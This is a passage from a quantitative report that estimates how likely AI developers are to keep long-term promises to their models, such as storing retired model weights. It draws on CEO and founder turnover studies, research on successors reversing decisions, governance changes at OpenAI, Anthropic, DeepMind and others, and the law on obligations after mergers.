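This calculation assumes that the risk of leaving is the same every year. Over five years the assumption works well. Half of the S&P 500's chief executives took the job within the last five years, so about half of the companies still have the leader they had five years ago, and a constant 12% predicts 53%. Over longer periods it works less well, because the risk seems to rise with time in the job. Chen's figures for the 64 people who left in 2025 show the pattern:

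| Years in the job | Number who left | Share of those who got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 21 | 33% |
| 5–10 | 27 | 63% |
| 10–15 | 13 | 81% |
| Over 15 | 3 | – |

If companies appointed about the same number of chief executives each year, a new one has a 25% chance of lasting ten years, close to the 28% above. But one who has already served five years has only a 7% chance of serving ten more. The 7% is very rough, because it comes from a single year's departures and only three of the 64 people had served more than fifteen years. Still, it makes sense that the chance is lower after five years, because chief executives retire. In 2025, new chief executives in the S&P 500 were 54 on average, and those who left were about 63. Someone who took the job at 54 and kept it for thirty years would be 84, so even the 2% is probably too high for an ordinary chief executive.

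Chief executives become more likely to leave the longer they serve, so a model should expect a successor soon if the same person has run a company for ten years. New businesses, by contrast, become less likely to close as they age.

### Why published tenures disagree

Reports on chief executives more often give an average tenure than a turnover rate, and the averages differ by several years:

| Source | Companies and period | What it measures | Years |
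|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 500 large US companies, 2025 | Median for those who left | 6.2 |
| Chen | 500 large US companies, 2025 | Mean for those who left | 7.7 |
| Spencer Stuart | S&P 1500, 2025 | Mean for those who left | 8.5 |
| Russell Reynolds Associates | 13 stock indices worldwide, 2025 | Mean for those who left | 7.1 |
| O’Kelley and Combe | The same indices, first half of 2026 | Mean for those who left | 9.0 |
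| PwC | S&P 500, 2016–2025 | Mean for those still in the job | 7.5 |

A few very long tenures pull the means up. Rodney Sacks left Monster Beverage in 2025 after nearly 35 years, and leaving him out of the 64 people in Chen's data would lower the mean from 7.7 years to 7.3. The median would hardly change, so it is a better guide to a typical chief executive's tenure.

The companies also differ in size and country. Among chief executives who left S&P 500 companies in 2025, 45% had served five years or less, compared with 29% at the small companies in the S&P 1500. The worldwide figures include Japan, Britain and Australia, where succession practices differ.

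PwC's figure instead measures how long sitting chief executives have served so far. Counting incomplete tenures lowers the average, but a snapshot is also more likely to catch long-serving people, which raises it. Suppose one company changes its chief executive every two years and another every eighteen. Over eighteen years, nine people leave after two years each and one leaves after eighteen, so the mean completed tenure is 3.6 years. On a random day, the first company's chief executive has served one year on average and the second company's has served nine, for a mean of five. If the risk of leaving is constant, the two effects cancel out, and the average time served so far equals the average completed tenure.

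Averages from short periods are the least reliable. In the first quarter of 2025, 21 chief executives left S&P 500 companies after an average of 8.3 years. A year later, 22 left after an average of 11.8 years, according to O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index*. In a group that small, one tenure of 35 years raises the average by more than a year. For the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, the average rose from 1.1 to 12.5 years over the same period.

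O'Kelley and Combe take the longer tenures of early 2026 as a sign of greater stability. The fall in the number of departures supports this, but the longer tenures are weak evidence, because the average tenure of departing chief executives also rises when several veterans leave at once. Anyone who was relying on one of those veterans to keep a promise can then no longer count on that person being in charge.

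The turnover rate is the more useful figure for estimating how long a chief executive who makes a promise will stay in the job, because it covers every company, including those whose chief executive has not left yet. In a stable group, dividing the number of companies by the number of departures per year also gives the mean completed tenure. For Equilar's 500 companies and 64 departures, that is 7.8 years, close to the 7.7 that Chen reports.

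An average of about 11% of technology, media and telecommunications companies in the S&P 1500 changed their chief executive each year in 2024 and 2025, close to the rate for all industries. The rate was unusually high in 2025, at 14%, as the number of changes rose from 18 to 33. Technology chief executives who left that year had served 11.3 years on average, the longest of any industry.

### Departures that takeovers cause

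A chief executive can also lose control when another company buys the business. An acquired company drops out of the S&P 500 instead of appointing somebody new, so counts of appointments probably leave out most of these cases. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2006) includes them. It followed the companies on the Fortune 500 lists from 1992 to 2005 and checked each spring whether the same person was still in charge.

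They call a change internal if the company stayed listed and its board was responsible for the succession, and external if it came through a merger, a bankruptcy or a delisting. After a merger, they count the acquired company's chief executive as gone unless that person leads the combined company, because even those who stay usually lose pay and power. This is the right test for a promise, since a former chief executive who now runs a division may be unable to keep promises made while leading the company.

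Internal turnover averaged 11.8% a year and external turnover 3.1%, for a total of 14.9%. The internal rate is almost the same as PwC's rate for 2016 to 2025. Kaplan and Minton cite earlier studies, which also left out takeovers, that found rates of about 10% a year for the 1970s and 1980s and about 11% for the following decade. The chance that a large company's board changes its chief executive in a given year has therefore stayed between about 10% and 13% for half a century. The magazine strategy+business reported a worldwide rate of 14.3% for 2006, near Kaplan and Minton's total.

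Total turnover averaged 12.7% a year from 1992 to 1997 and 16.5% from 1998 to 2005. Single years varied much more: turnover was 25.0% in 2000 and 6.4% in 2003.

| Yearly turnover | Same person after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the lowest in PwC's range | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 12%, the average since 2016 | 28% | 8% | 2% |
| 13%, the highest in PwC's range | 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
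| 14.9%, with takeovers | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

The last row already includes many changes of owner, so multiplying it by a separate chance that the company avoids a takeover would count those changes twice.

Even the last row may be too optimistic. Kaplan and Minton also checked how many of the chief executives of 1992 still held the same job in 1997. Only 35% did, although a yearly turnover rate of 12.7% would have left 51%. Of those in charge in 1998, 24% remained in 2003, although the average rate for the period would have left 41%. Turnover was especially high from 1998 to 2002, which is part of the explanation. Another part may be that new chief executives rarely leave right away. They lower the yearly rate, but a group fixed in 1992 contains fewer and fewer of them as time passes. Neither explanation seems large enough to account for the whole difference.

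Chief executives are also more likely to leave when their company's shares do badly. In the years after 1997, a chief executive whose company's shares beat its industry by one standard deviation (about 38 percentage points) had a 7.5% chance of leaving in a given year for internal reasons, compared with 18.1% for one whose company's shares trailed by the same amount. Kaplan and Minton found this link even for departures that nobody described as forced, which suggests that many "voluntary" exits are not voluntary. They found no clear effect from takeover defences and similar rules that protect managers.

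The first chief executive to inherit a promise tends to take over when the company is doing badly. PwC found that S&P 500 companies had trailed the index by an average of 12 percentage points over the two years before they appointed their current chief executives. A new chief executive of a struggling company usually looks for costs to cut, and storing old models could be one of them.

### Founders of start-ups

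Founders lose the top job quickly in most start-ups. Wasserman (2011), in *The Founder's Dilemma*, studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. When the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year, only 40% still held the job. Fewer than a quarter led their company's initial public offering. Wasserman presented later data in a Stanford lecture, STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024). In that data, half of the founders had lost the job a little after the fourth year.

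Wasserman told Voyles in an interview that 52% of founder-CEOs had lost the position by the time their company raised its third round of financing, and that nearly three quarters of those had not left the job voluntarily. Founders of successful companies are also at risk, because a fast-growing company may soon need skills that its founder lacks, and its investors often have the votes to insist on a change.

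Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found a much lower figure. Of 11,929 venture-backed companies started between 1995 and 2008, only about 15% replaced any founder. The definitions explain at least some of the gap. Ewens and Marx record a replacement when a new executive joins and takes a title that a founder held, according to Harvard Business Review's *What Happens to a Startup When Venture Capitalists Replace the Founder*. A founder who hands over to a co-founder would not count. Their sample also includes founders in every role, and companies that failed before anyone could replace the founder. Three quarters of venture-backed start-ups become worth nothing to their owners, according to an earlier study that they cite.

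Wasserman's figures are probably the better guide for a company that lasts, because a promise matters only if the company still exists to keep it. The figures imply that a start-up's founder has a roughly 15% to 20% chance of losing the job each year, which is higher than the chance for the chief executive of a large company.

Ewens and Marx also tested whether replacing founders helps companies. In the raw data, companies that replaced founders had worse outcomes, but investors may replace founders because a company is already in trouble. To separate cause from effect, they used changes in 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. Where courts enforce these agreements strictly, experienced executives are harder to hire, so investors have fewer candidates to replace a founder. Replacements that resulted from the legal changes made a stock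 market listing or a good sale more likely. The benefit seemed larger when the founder left the company altogether, though almost 40% of replaced founders stayed on.

If that is right, investors have a sound financial reason to replace founders, and a founder's personal commitment to a promise gives them no reason not to. A young AI company that depends on outside investors could lose the person who made a promise within a few years, just when the company is doing well.

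### Founders who reach the stock market

Founders who are still in charge when their company lists have already passed the stage at which most lose the job, and they last much longer. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, collected data on 3,290 US companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. A dual-class company is one with super-voting shares. The table gives the chance that a founder who was chief executive at the listing still was seven years later:

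| Companies | With super-voting shares | With one vote per share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 84% | 77% |
| Other industries | 69% | 63% |
| All | 75% | 67% |

At a turnover rate of 12% a year, 41% of chief executives would last seven years. The founders of technology companies with super-voting shares left at an average rate of about 2.5% a year. If that rate continued, 78% of them would still be in charge after ten years.

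These figures are too favourable to use as a forecast, because Adams and Ferreira could include only companies that were still in their data after seven years. The figures leave out, for example, a founder who lost control when another firm bought the company in the third year. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) deals with this by counting a sale of the company as the end of the chief executive's tenure. It compares 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with 158 similar venture-backed companies that had one vote per share. A founder was chief executive in 89% of the dual-class companies and 42% of the others.

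Aran and colleagues estimated that half of the dual-class chief executives had left within 5.6 years of the listing, compared with 4.4 years in the other group. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for people still in the job when the study ended. Yearly turnover was 10.1% in the dual-class group and 13.8% in the other. At those rates, 34% of the dual-class chief executives and 23% of the others would still be in charge after ten years.

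Almost all of the difference came from takeovers. By July 2025, a sale, liquidation or delisting had ended the tenure of 16% of the chief executives in the dual-class group and 32% in the other group. Without those cases, turnover was nearly the same, at 7.0% and 7.6% a year. Super-voting shares seem to have made chief executives less likely to lose their jobs in a takeover, but not less likely to be dismissed by the board or to resign. Adams and Ferreira also conclude that there is no evidence of longer tenures at dual-class companies, but they rely partly on averages that treat unfinished tenures as if they had ended. This understates tenures most at dual-class companies, because many of them listed only recently.

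The protection was weak partly because few of these chief executives had full control. Only 11 of the 79 held a majority of the votes after the listing. On average they held 26%, less than the 37% that venture capital investors held together. When Lyft, a ride-hailing company, listed in 2019, its two founders had about 48% of the votes between them, and an investors' association warned that they could control the company indefinitely. Four years later one of them, Logan Green, stepped down as chief executive and an outsider took over.

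Founders with more than half of the votes are harder to remove. Mark Zuckerberg still has voting control of Meta, which listed in 2012. Elon Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, but has more than 80% of the votes. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable turnover rate for founders like these. Aran and colleagues found that, across the whole dual-class group, having more votes did not weaken the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's departure. Some very powerful founders evidently do give up the job when things go badly.

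The largest companies give a hint of how long such founders might last. Founders who led S&P 1500 companies had served 21 years on average when they left, according to Spencer Stuart's *From Founder-Led to Founder-Inspired* (2024). But this average has the same weakness as the histories of very old companies, because it includes only founders who kept the job until their company was large enough for the index. It also counts the years before the company listed, so a founder who has already run a company for ten years should not expect another 21.

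A founder with a voting majority at a technology company that stays independent seems to have about an 80% chance of still being in charge after ten years. This estimate matches the rate that Adams and Ferreira found, with no increase for the voting majority. The same rate would give a 47% chance over thirty years, but the founder's age makes that doubtful. In the study by Aran and colleagues, chief executives of dual-class companies were 45 on average when their companies listed, so they would be 75 on average thirty years later. Few leaders of large companies work to that age, though a founder with control is freer than most to do so.

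A founder can also influence a promise without being chief executive. Spencer Stuart found that 45% of founders who stepped down as chief executive stayed on as chair of the board, compared with 33% of other departing chief executives. Super-voting shares also give a founder extra votes for as long as the shares last. Of the chief executives who took over from founders between 2015 and 2022, 21% lost the job within two years, compared with 16% of S&P 1500 chief executives in general. A promise made under a long-serving founder may therefore come to depend on two new leaders in quick succession.

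### Whether successors undo earlier decisions

A change of chief executive affects a promise only if the successor acts differently. Nobody has counted how often successors break their predecessors' promises. The nearest evidence is about businesses that one chief executive bought or started and the next sold or closed.

In *CEO turnover and the firm's investment decisions*, Weisbach (1995) studied when companies sold their large acquisitions. They became more likely to sell an acquisition around a change of chief executive if it sold at a loss or the press considered it unprofitable. The increase was about the same whether the old chief executive had resigned or had apparently just retired at 65, which suggests that the change of person mattered, and not only the crisis that may have led to it. But the evidence was thin, because companies in the sample sold only ten acquisitions after a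 change of chief executive.

*CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2013) repeated the test on a much larger sample of 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 US companies between 1980 and 2009. The chance that a company sold assets or closed operations was 21.2% in the year after the chief executive changed, and fell steadily to 13.7% by the eighth year. When the previous chief executive had left because of death, illness or retirement, the chance fell from 27% to 13%.

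Companies that change their chief executive may differ from those that don't, so Pan and colleagues also compared each company with itself at different times, adjusting for its age, its finances and the age of its chief executive. The annual chance of a sale or closure was 3.2 percentage points higher in a chief executive's first three years than later in the tenure. After a forced departure, the difference was 5 percentage points.

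They then examined the business units, or segments, that companies report in their accounts. In an average year, companies sold or closed about 10% of them. For the least profitable tenth of segments, that yearly chance rose by 7.3 percentage points once the chief executive who had set up the segment was gone. The change of chief executive made no significant difference for the other segments.

Pan and colleagues think that chief executives hold on to bad investments because selling them would mean admitting a mistake, while a successor has nothing to admit. They found evidence against another explanation, that each chief executive keeps the businesses he or she is best at running. If that were the reason, new leaders would also sell profitable segments that did not suit them, and companies with only one line of business would show little change, but neither was true.

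Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of dropping an unprofitable segment while the chief executive who set it up is in charge. After three years, 73% of such segments would remain. Under a successor, the yearly chance would be 7.3 percentage points higher, at 17.3%, and 57% would remain. So new chief executives reverse their predecessors' decisions noticeably more often than the predecessors do themselves, but even the worst segments are more likely than not to survive a successor's first three years.

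A promise to a model differs from a business unit in ways that partly offset each other. A company that sells a division receives money and usually breaks no commitment, whereas one that deletes old weights saves only the cost of storage and may embarrass itself in public. The studies may therefore overstate the risk to a promise that costs little to keep. But a division has managers, employees and customers who will argue for keeping it. A retired model may have nobody inside the company to speak for it, and a new chief executive could let the promise lapse without deciding to.

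The findings apply more directly to expensive promises. A large payment that falls due years after a model did its work would look to a new chief executive much like a predecessor's bad acquisition, because it costs money, brings in nothing new and could be blamed on the person who agreed to it. Storing weights, provided that it stays cheap, is closer to the ordinary business segments, which were about as likely to survive after a change of leadership as before. A developer can make an expensive promise less vulnerable to such a change, for example by paying the money into escrow while the chief executive who agreed to it is still in charge.

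Reversals were common even after retirements, so a friendly succession is not enough to protect a promise. They were rarer when the old leadership kept more influence. If the previous chief executive stayed on as chairman, the yearly chance that the company would drop one of that person's unprofitable segments was 2.7 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, during the successor's first three years. Reversals were also rarer when more of the old executives sat on the board, and more common when the new chief executive came from outside the company.

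Large companies mostly promote from within. PwC found that 20% of the chief executives that S&P 500 companies appointed over the last decade were outsiders. But fewer former chief executives now stay on to oversee their successors. In 2025, 17% of the S&P 1500 companies that changed chief executives made their outgoing chief executive the executive chair, down from 30% two years earlier.

The board changes even when the chief executive stays. Pan and colleagues found that the share of directors who had joined since the chief executive took office grew by about five percentage points a year. At that pace, about half of the directors who approved a promise in 2026 would have left by 2036, and a chief executive who wanted to keep it would have to persuade new directors who had never agreed to it.

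## AI developers since 2010

The leading AI developers are young, but their short record gives a first check on the rates from other industries. Ten well-known developers were active at the end of 2022, and nine of them were independent. By September 2026, one of the nine had agreed to sell itself, and six of the ten had lost their first chief executive.

### Ten developers active at the end of 2022

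The cohort consists of companies that set out to develop general-purpose AI models and were active at the end of 2022. A company counts as independent if no other company owns most of it. The last column gives the month at which each developer's record is censored, so later events are not counted.

| Developer | Founded | Independent? | Change of control or legal form | First chief executive | Followed to |
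|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | No | Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023 | Gave up the post in August 2026 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Yes | New legal form in 2025 | In post | September 2026 |
| AI21 Labs | 2017 | Yes | None | Both co-chief executives in post | December 2025 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Yes, but sale agreed | Cohere agreed to buy it in April 2026 | Left in October 2025 | September 2026 |
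| Cohere | 2019 | Yes | None | In post | September 2026 |
| Stability AI | 2019 | Yes | New investors rescued it in June 2024 | Left in March 2024 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Yes | Listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 | In post | November 2026 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Yes | Google licensed its technology and hired its founders in August 2024 | Left in August 2024 | December 2025 |
| Adept | 2022 | Yes | Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 | Left in June 2024 | June 2024 |
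| Inflection | 2022 | Yes | Microsoft made a similar deal in March 2024 | Left in March 2024 | December 2025 |

The count may already be out of date, because the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia was negotiating to buy AI21 Labs.

In 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. Amazon did much the same with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. A count of takeovers would miss these deals because each company kept its name and legal existence, but all three companies stopped competing to build the largest models. If Inflection had promised to store an old model, it would still have been bound by that promise in 2025, but most of the people who had worked on the model were at Microsoft.

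Relying on the chief executive instead of the company would not have worked much better. Noam Shazeer, the first chief executive of Character.AI, went to Google in 2024 and has since left for OpenAI, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

Aleph Alpha changed its leader and then agreed to change its owner. Jonas Andrulis, who founded the German company in 2019, stepped down as chief executive in October 2025. Managers close to the Schwarz Group, a retail company that owned part of Aleph Alpha, took over, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. Aleph Alpha announced that Andrulis would stay on as chairman, which might have given earlier decisions some protection. But according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*, he was no longer going to become chairman, although he was still the largest shareholder,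 with 28%.

In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, as Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters. Cohere announced a definitive agreement on September 16, which still needed regulators' approval. The companies call the deal a merger, but the combined business will use Cohere's name, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, presented the agreement. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), from the news site BetaKit, gives late 2026 as the expected closing date. If the deal closes on time, a promise that Andrulis made in September 2025 will have passed through two sets of managers in about fifteen months.

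### DeepMind under Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million, when DeepMind was a little over three years old. As conditions of the sale, DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. Google has never published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how binding they were. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give DeepMind more autonomy, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

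In 2018 Google publicly pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, was one of the announcement's two signatories. DeepMind still had the same owner and chief executive as in 2014. This is only one case, and the pledge was a company policy, not a contract, but it is an example of a company ending a commitment because it no longer wanted to keep it.

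In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Hassabis gave up the post in August 2026 after 16 years as chief executive, about twice the average tenure of departing chief executives at large US companies. He became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Nolan, Hassabis had already begun to step back from daily management, and the change made this formal. At the time, the unit's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for competitors.

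Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet. Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive by title. Hassabis's successor was an insider, and Hassabis stayed on as chairman. In the study by Pan and colleagues, both are associated with fewer reversals. But Google has had the final say over DeepMind's promises since 2014, whatever title the head of the unit has.

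### OpenAI's board and legal form

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit without a chief executive. Sam Altman, one of its co-founders, became chief executive in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote on who sat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been consistently candid with them. The company then had two interim chief executives in three days. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

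An annual check of who ran OpenAI, like Kaplan and Minton's for the Fortune 500, would have shown no change of chief executive, even though the balance of power had shifted. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because the employees and the main investor took his side. A promise to a model that relied on those directors to hold Altman to it would have lost most of its enforcers within a week.

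OpenAI has also abandoned a promise without a lasting change of leader or owner. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received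 about 27%.

OpenAI may soon have public shareholders too. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but in September it ruled out listing that year. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) links the delay to concern about the pace of AI development. Altman was still chief executive at the time.

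In eleven years OpenAI has been a nonprofit, then a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, and then a public benefit corporation under a foundation. Each change affected who could profit from breaking a promise or who could prevent it, though neither counts as a loss of independence.

### Anthropic's listing and its board

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent US regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents, and filed the public version in October. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November, with co-founder Dario Amodei still chief executive. Its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

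People who buy Anthropic's shares get very little power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides control between two groups:

| Group | What it holds | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| A company that seven co-founders own | One Class F share, with 50.1% of general votes | The other directors and most shareholder votes |
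| Public shareholders | Class A shares, with the remaining 49.9% | Little, unless the founders are divided |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Class E shares | Certain limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Class N shares | Almost nothing |

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that there were four of them in October 2026, with one seat empty. The chair was Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so two of the four had served less than six months.

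The trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees who wanted Anthropic to keep its promise to store old models' weights would therefore have to find directors who agreed and rely on them. The trust's power over the board is also limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay.

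The founders' share is unusual because it depends on a group instead of one person. Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their stock without losing their say, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it. If most of them cannot agree on a vote, the share follows the split among public shareholders. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The seven do not include Ben Mann, although Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

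To estimate roughly how long such a group might keep control, suppose each of the seven has a 5% chance per year of leaving the founders' company, independently of the others, and nobody replaces them. The chance that at least three remain after ten years is then 90%, compared with 60% for a single founder with the same risk. After thirty years, the group's chance of still having at least three members falls to 17%, below the single founder's 21% chance of remaining, because the most likely number of founders left is one. The departures would probably not be independent, since a serious quarrel could drive out several founders at once.

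The structure makes an unwanted takeover very difficult. A sale of the whole company would normally need approval from a board that the trust mostly chose, and then a shareholder vote that the founders control. But the structure doesn't protect the company from running out of money. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that before the listing Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and was bringing in more cash than it spent, but had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. The cash should carry it through a few bad years. But if revenue fell far short of what it needs to meet those commitments, creditors could end up in charge of the company, and the votes of any class of shares would matter much less.

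### Developers that started after 2022

Three later entrants are too recent for the cohort:

| Developer | Founded | Owner | First chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | SpaceX, since February 2026 | Elon Musk, still in charge in September 2026 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Independent in September 2026 | Arthur Mensch, in post at the end of 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Independent at the end of 2025 | Daniel Gross left for Meta in mid-2025 |

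xAI has had the most changes of ownership of any developer here. Musk founded it in 2023 and merged it in March 2025 with X, the social network he already controlled. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026, and SpaceX itself listed in June. The company that owed xAI's promises therefore acquired a new parent, a much larger set of businesses and millions of potential shareholders within about fifteen months. But Musk made the important decisions throughout, and still controls SpaceX. Anyone who counts changes of owner would class xAI as unstable, whereas the person who decides whether to keep its promises has not changed at all.

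Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, stayed independent when Meta tried to buy it, but Meta then hired its chief executive. Another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, took over. He had been one of the directors who dismissed Altman.

### Rates per company-year

The cohort's rates count events per company-year from January 1, 2023. Counting from each company's founding would add about thirty company-years, but it would miss any closures in those earlier years, because the cohort includes only developers still active at the end of 2022. It would also miss some sales, such as Alphabet's 2022 purchase of Vicarious, which set out in 2010 to build human-level AI. DeepMind already belonged to Google in 2023, so it counts only towards the leadership rate.

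| Event | Number | Company-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed sale of the company | 0 | 28.5 | 0% | 0% to 13% |
| Completed or agreed sale | 1 | 28.1 | 3.6% | 0.1% to 20% |
| Sale, or a deal like Inflection's | 4 | 24.9 | 16% | 4% to 41% |
| First chief executive leaves | 6 | 26.2 | 23% | 8% to 50% |

The company-years differ because each count stops including a company once the event being counted happens to it. The intervals assume that events occur independently at a constant rate. At a rate of 13% a year, the chance of no completed sale in 28.5 company-years would be exp(−0.13 × 28.5), or about 2.5%. This is the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95% interval, so any rate up to 13% is compatible with seeing no completed sales.

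One completed or agreed sale in 28.1 company-years is too little evidence to estimate how often AI developers are sold. The resulting rate is close to the 4.6% of US listed companies that merge each year, but a much lower underlying rate could also have produced it. At 4.6%, one would expect 1.3 sales in 28.1 company-years. At 1.3% a year, the rate at which Hannah's industrial giants disappeared after 1960, one would expect 0.4, with a 31% chance of at least one. With 200 company-years, the expected numbers would be about nine and under three, which would be much easier to tell apart, but ten developers would need twenty years to build up that record.

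The broader count, which includes the deals of 2024, is more useful for comparison with other new industries. Klepper counted a car maker as gone when it stopped making cars, whatever became of the company, and about 15% of car makers left each year in the industry's first decade. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI similarly stopped building the largest models. The cohort's 16% is therefore about normal for a new industry, although the interval includes both half and double that rate.

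AI developers differ most clearly from large companies in how often their chief executives leave. They had six departures in 26.2 company-years, compared with about three expected at the S&P 500's turnover rate of 12% a year. The chance of six or more at that rate is about 10%, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Counting Altman's five-day removal as a seventh departure would raise the developers' rate to 27% a year. Their record is closer to the rate at which start-up founders lose the top job, 15% to 20% a year, which makes sense because most of the ten developers were start-ups.

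These rates are probably a little too high because the cohort leaves out two Chinese developers that meet its rule, Zhipu and MiniMax. Both stayed independent under their first chief executives through 2025 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Including them would add six company-years and no events, which would lower the leadership rate from 23% to 19% and the rate of completed or agreed sales from 3.6% to 2.9%.

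Projecting the rates forward makes the uncertainty much larger:

| If the rate stayed constant | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Company has not been sold | 70% (14% to 99%) | 34% (0.3% to 97%) |
| First chief executive still in post | 10% (0.7% to 43%) | 0.1% (0% to 8%) |

An interval from 0.3% to 97% gives almost no information. The figures for chief executives are a little more informative, since even the most favourable rate leaves only an 8% chance of still being in the job after thirty years. Age alone would suggest a similarly low chance.

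The real uncertainty is greater than these intervals show. Three of the six departures came from the same kind of deal within five months, when training costs were rising quickly and competition authorities were watching large takeovers closely. Events with a shared cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent events. The count also follows each company for less than four years, so it contains no evidence about the tenth year after 2022 or any later year. The thirty-year figures therefore depend entirely on the assumption of a constant rate, which was wrong for new businesses and for chief executives.

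The smaller companies belong in the count because leaving them out would select the winners after the fact. Today's leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, both kept their independence and their chief executives, so counting only them would give a rate of zero for both events. In the first half of 2023 investors valued Anthropic and Inflection at about $4 billion each. Anyone comparing the two companies' promises to AI models then would have had little reason to expect that, three years later, Anthropic would have carried out the largest share listing in history and Inflection would have lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

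For a developer that is already very large, the records of listed companies and industrial giants are still better evidence about ownership than this cohort. They cover thousands of companies or many decades, and nothing in the cohort contradicts them. The cohort adds a reason to watch for deals that remove a company's people but leave it legally intact, which the older records omit.

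## Debts, pensions and foundation-owned companies

Companies usually repay their bonds and pay the pensions they promised, even though they often have new owners and managers by the time the money is due. They do so mostly for legal reasons, which may not apply to a promise made to an AI model.

### What happens to obligations when a company is sold

When one company merges into another under Delaware law, the surviving company must take on the other's debts, liabilities and duties, and creditors can enforce them as if the survivor had incurred them itself (Delaware Code, section 259, *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger*, 2025). Anthropic and many other large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. If a developer signs a contract to pay a foundation $10 million in 2036 for a model's past work, and merges into a competitor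 in 2030, the competitor then owes the foundation that money.

Under the same section, the absorbed company's separate existence ends. Anthropic promised to keep old weights for at least its lifetime as a company, so a buyer might argue that the promise ended with the merger. Many acquisitions avoid this problem because the buyer merges a new subsidiary into the target, which survives under a new parent. The target then still owes its own debts, although the parent usually doesn't. Whether the promise still holds could depend on which company the lawyers chose as the survivor, perhaps for tax reasons. A promise to keep the weights until a fixed date would not have this weakness.

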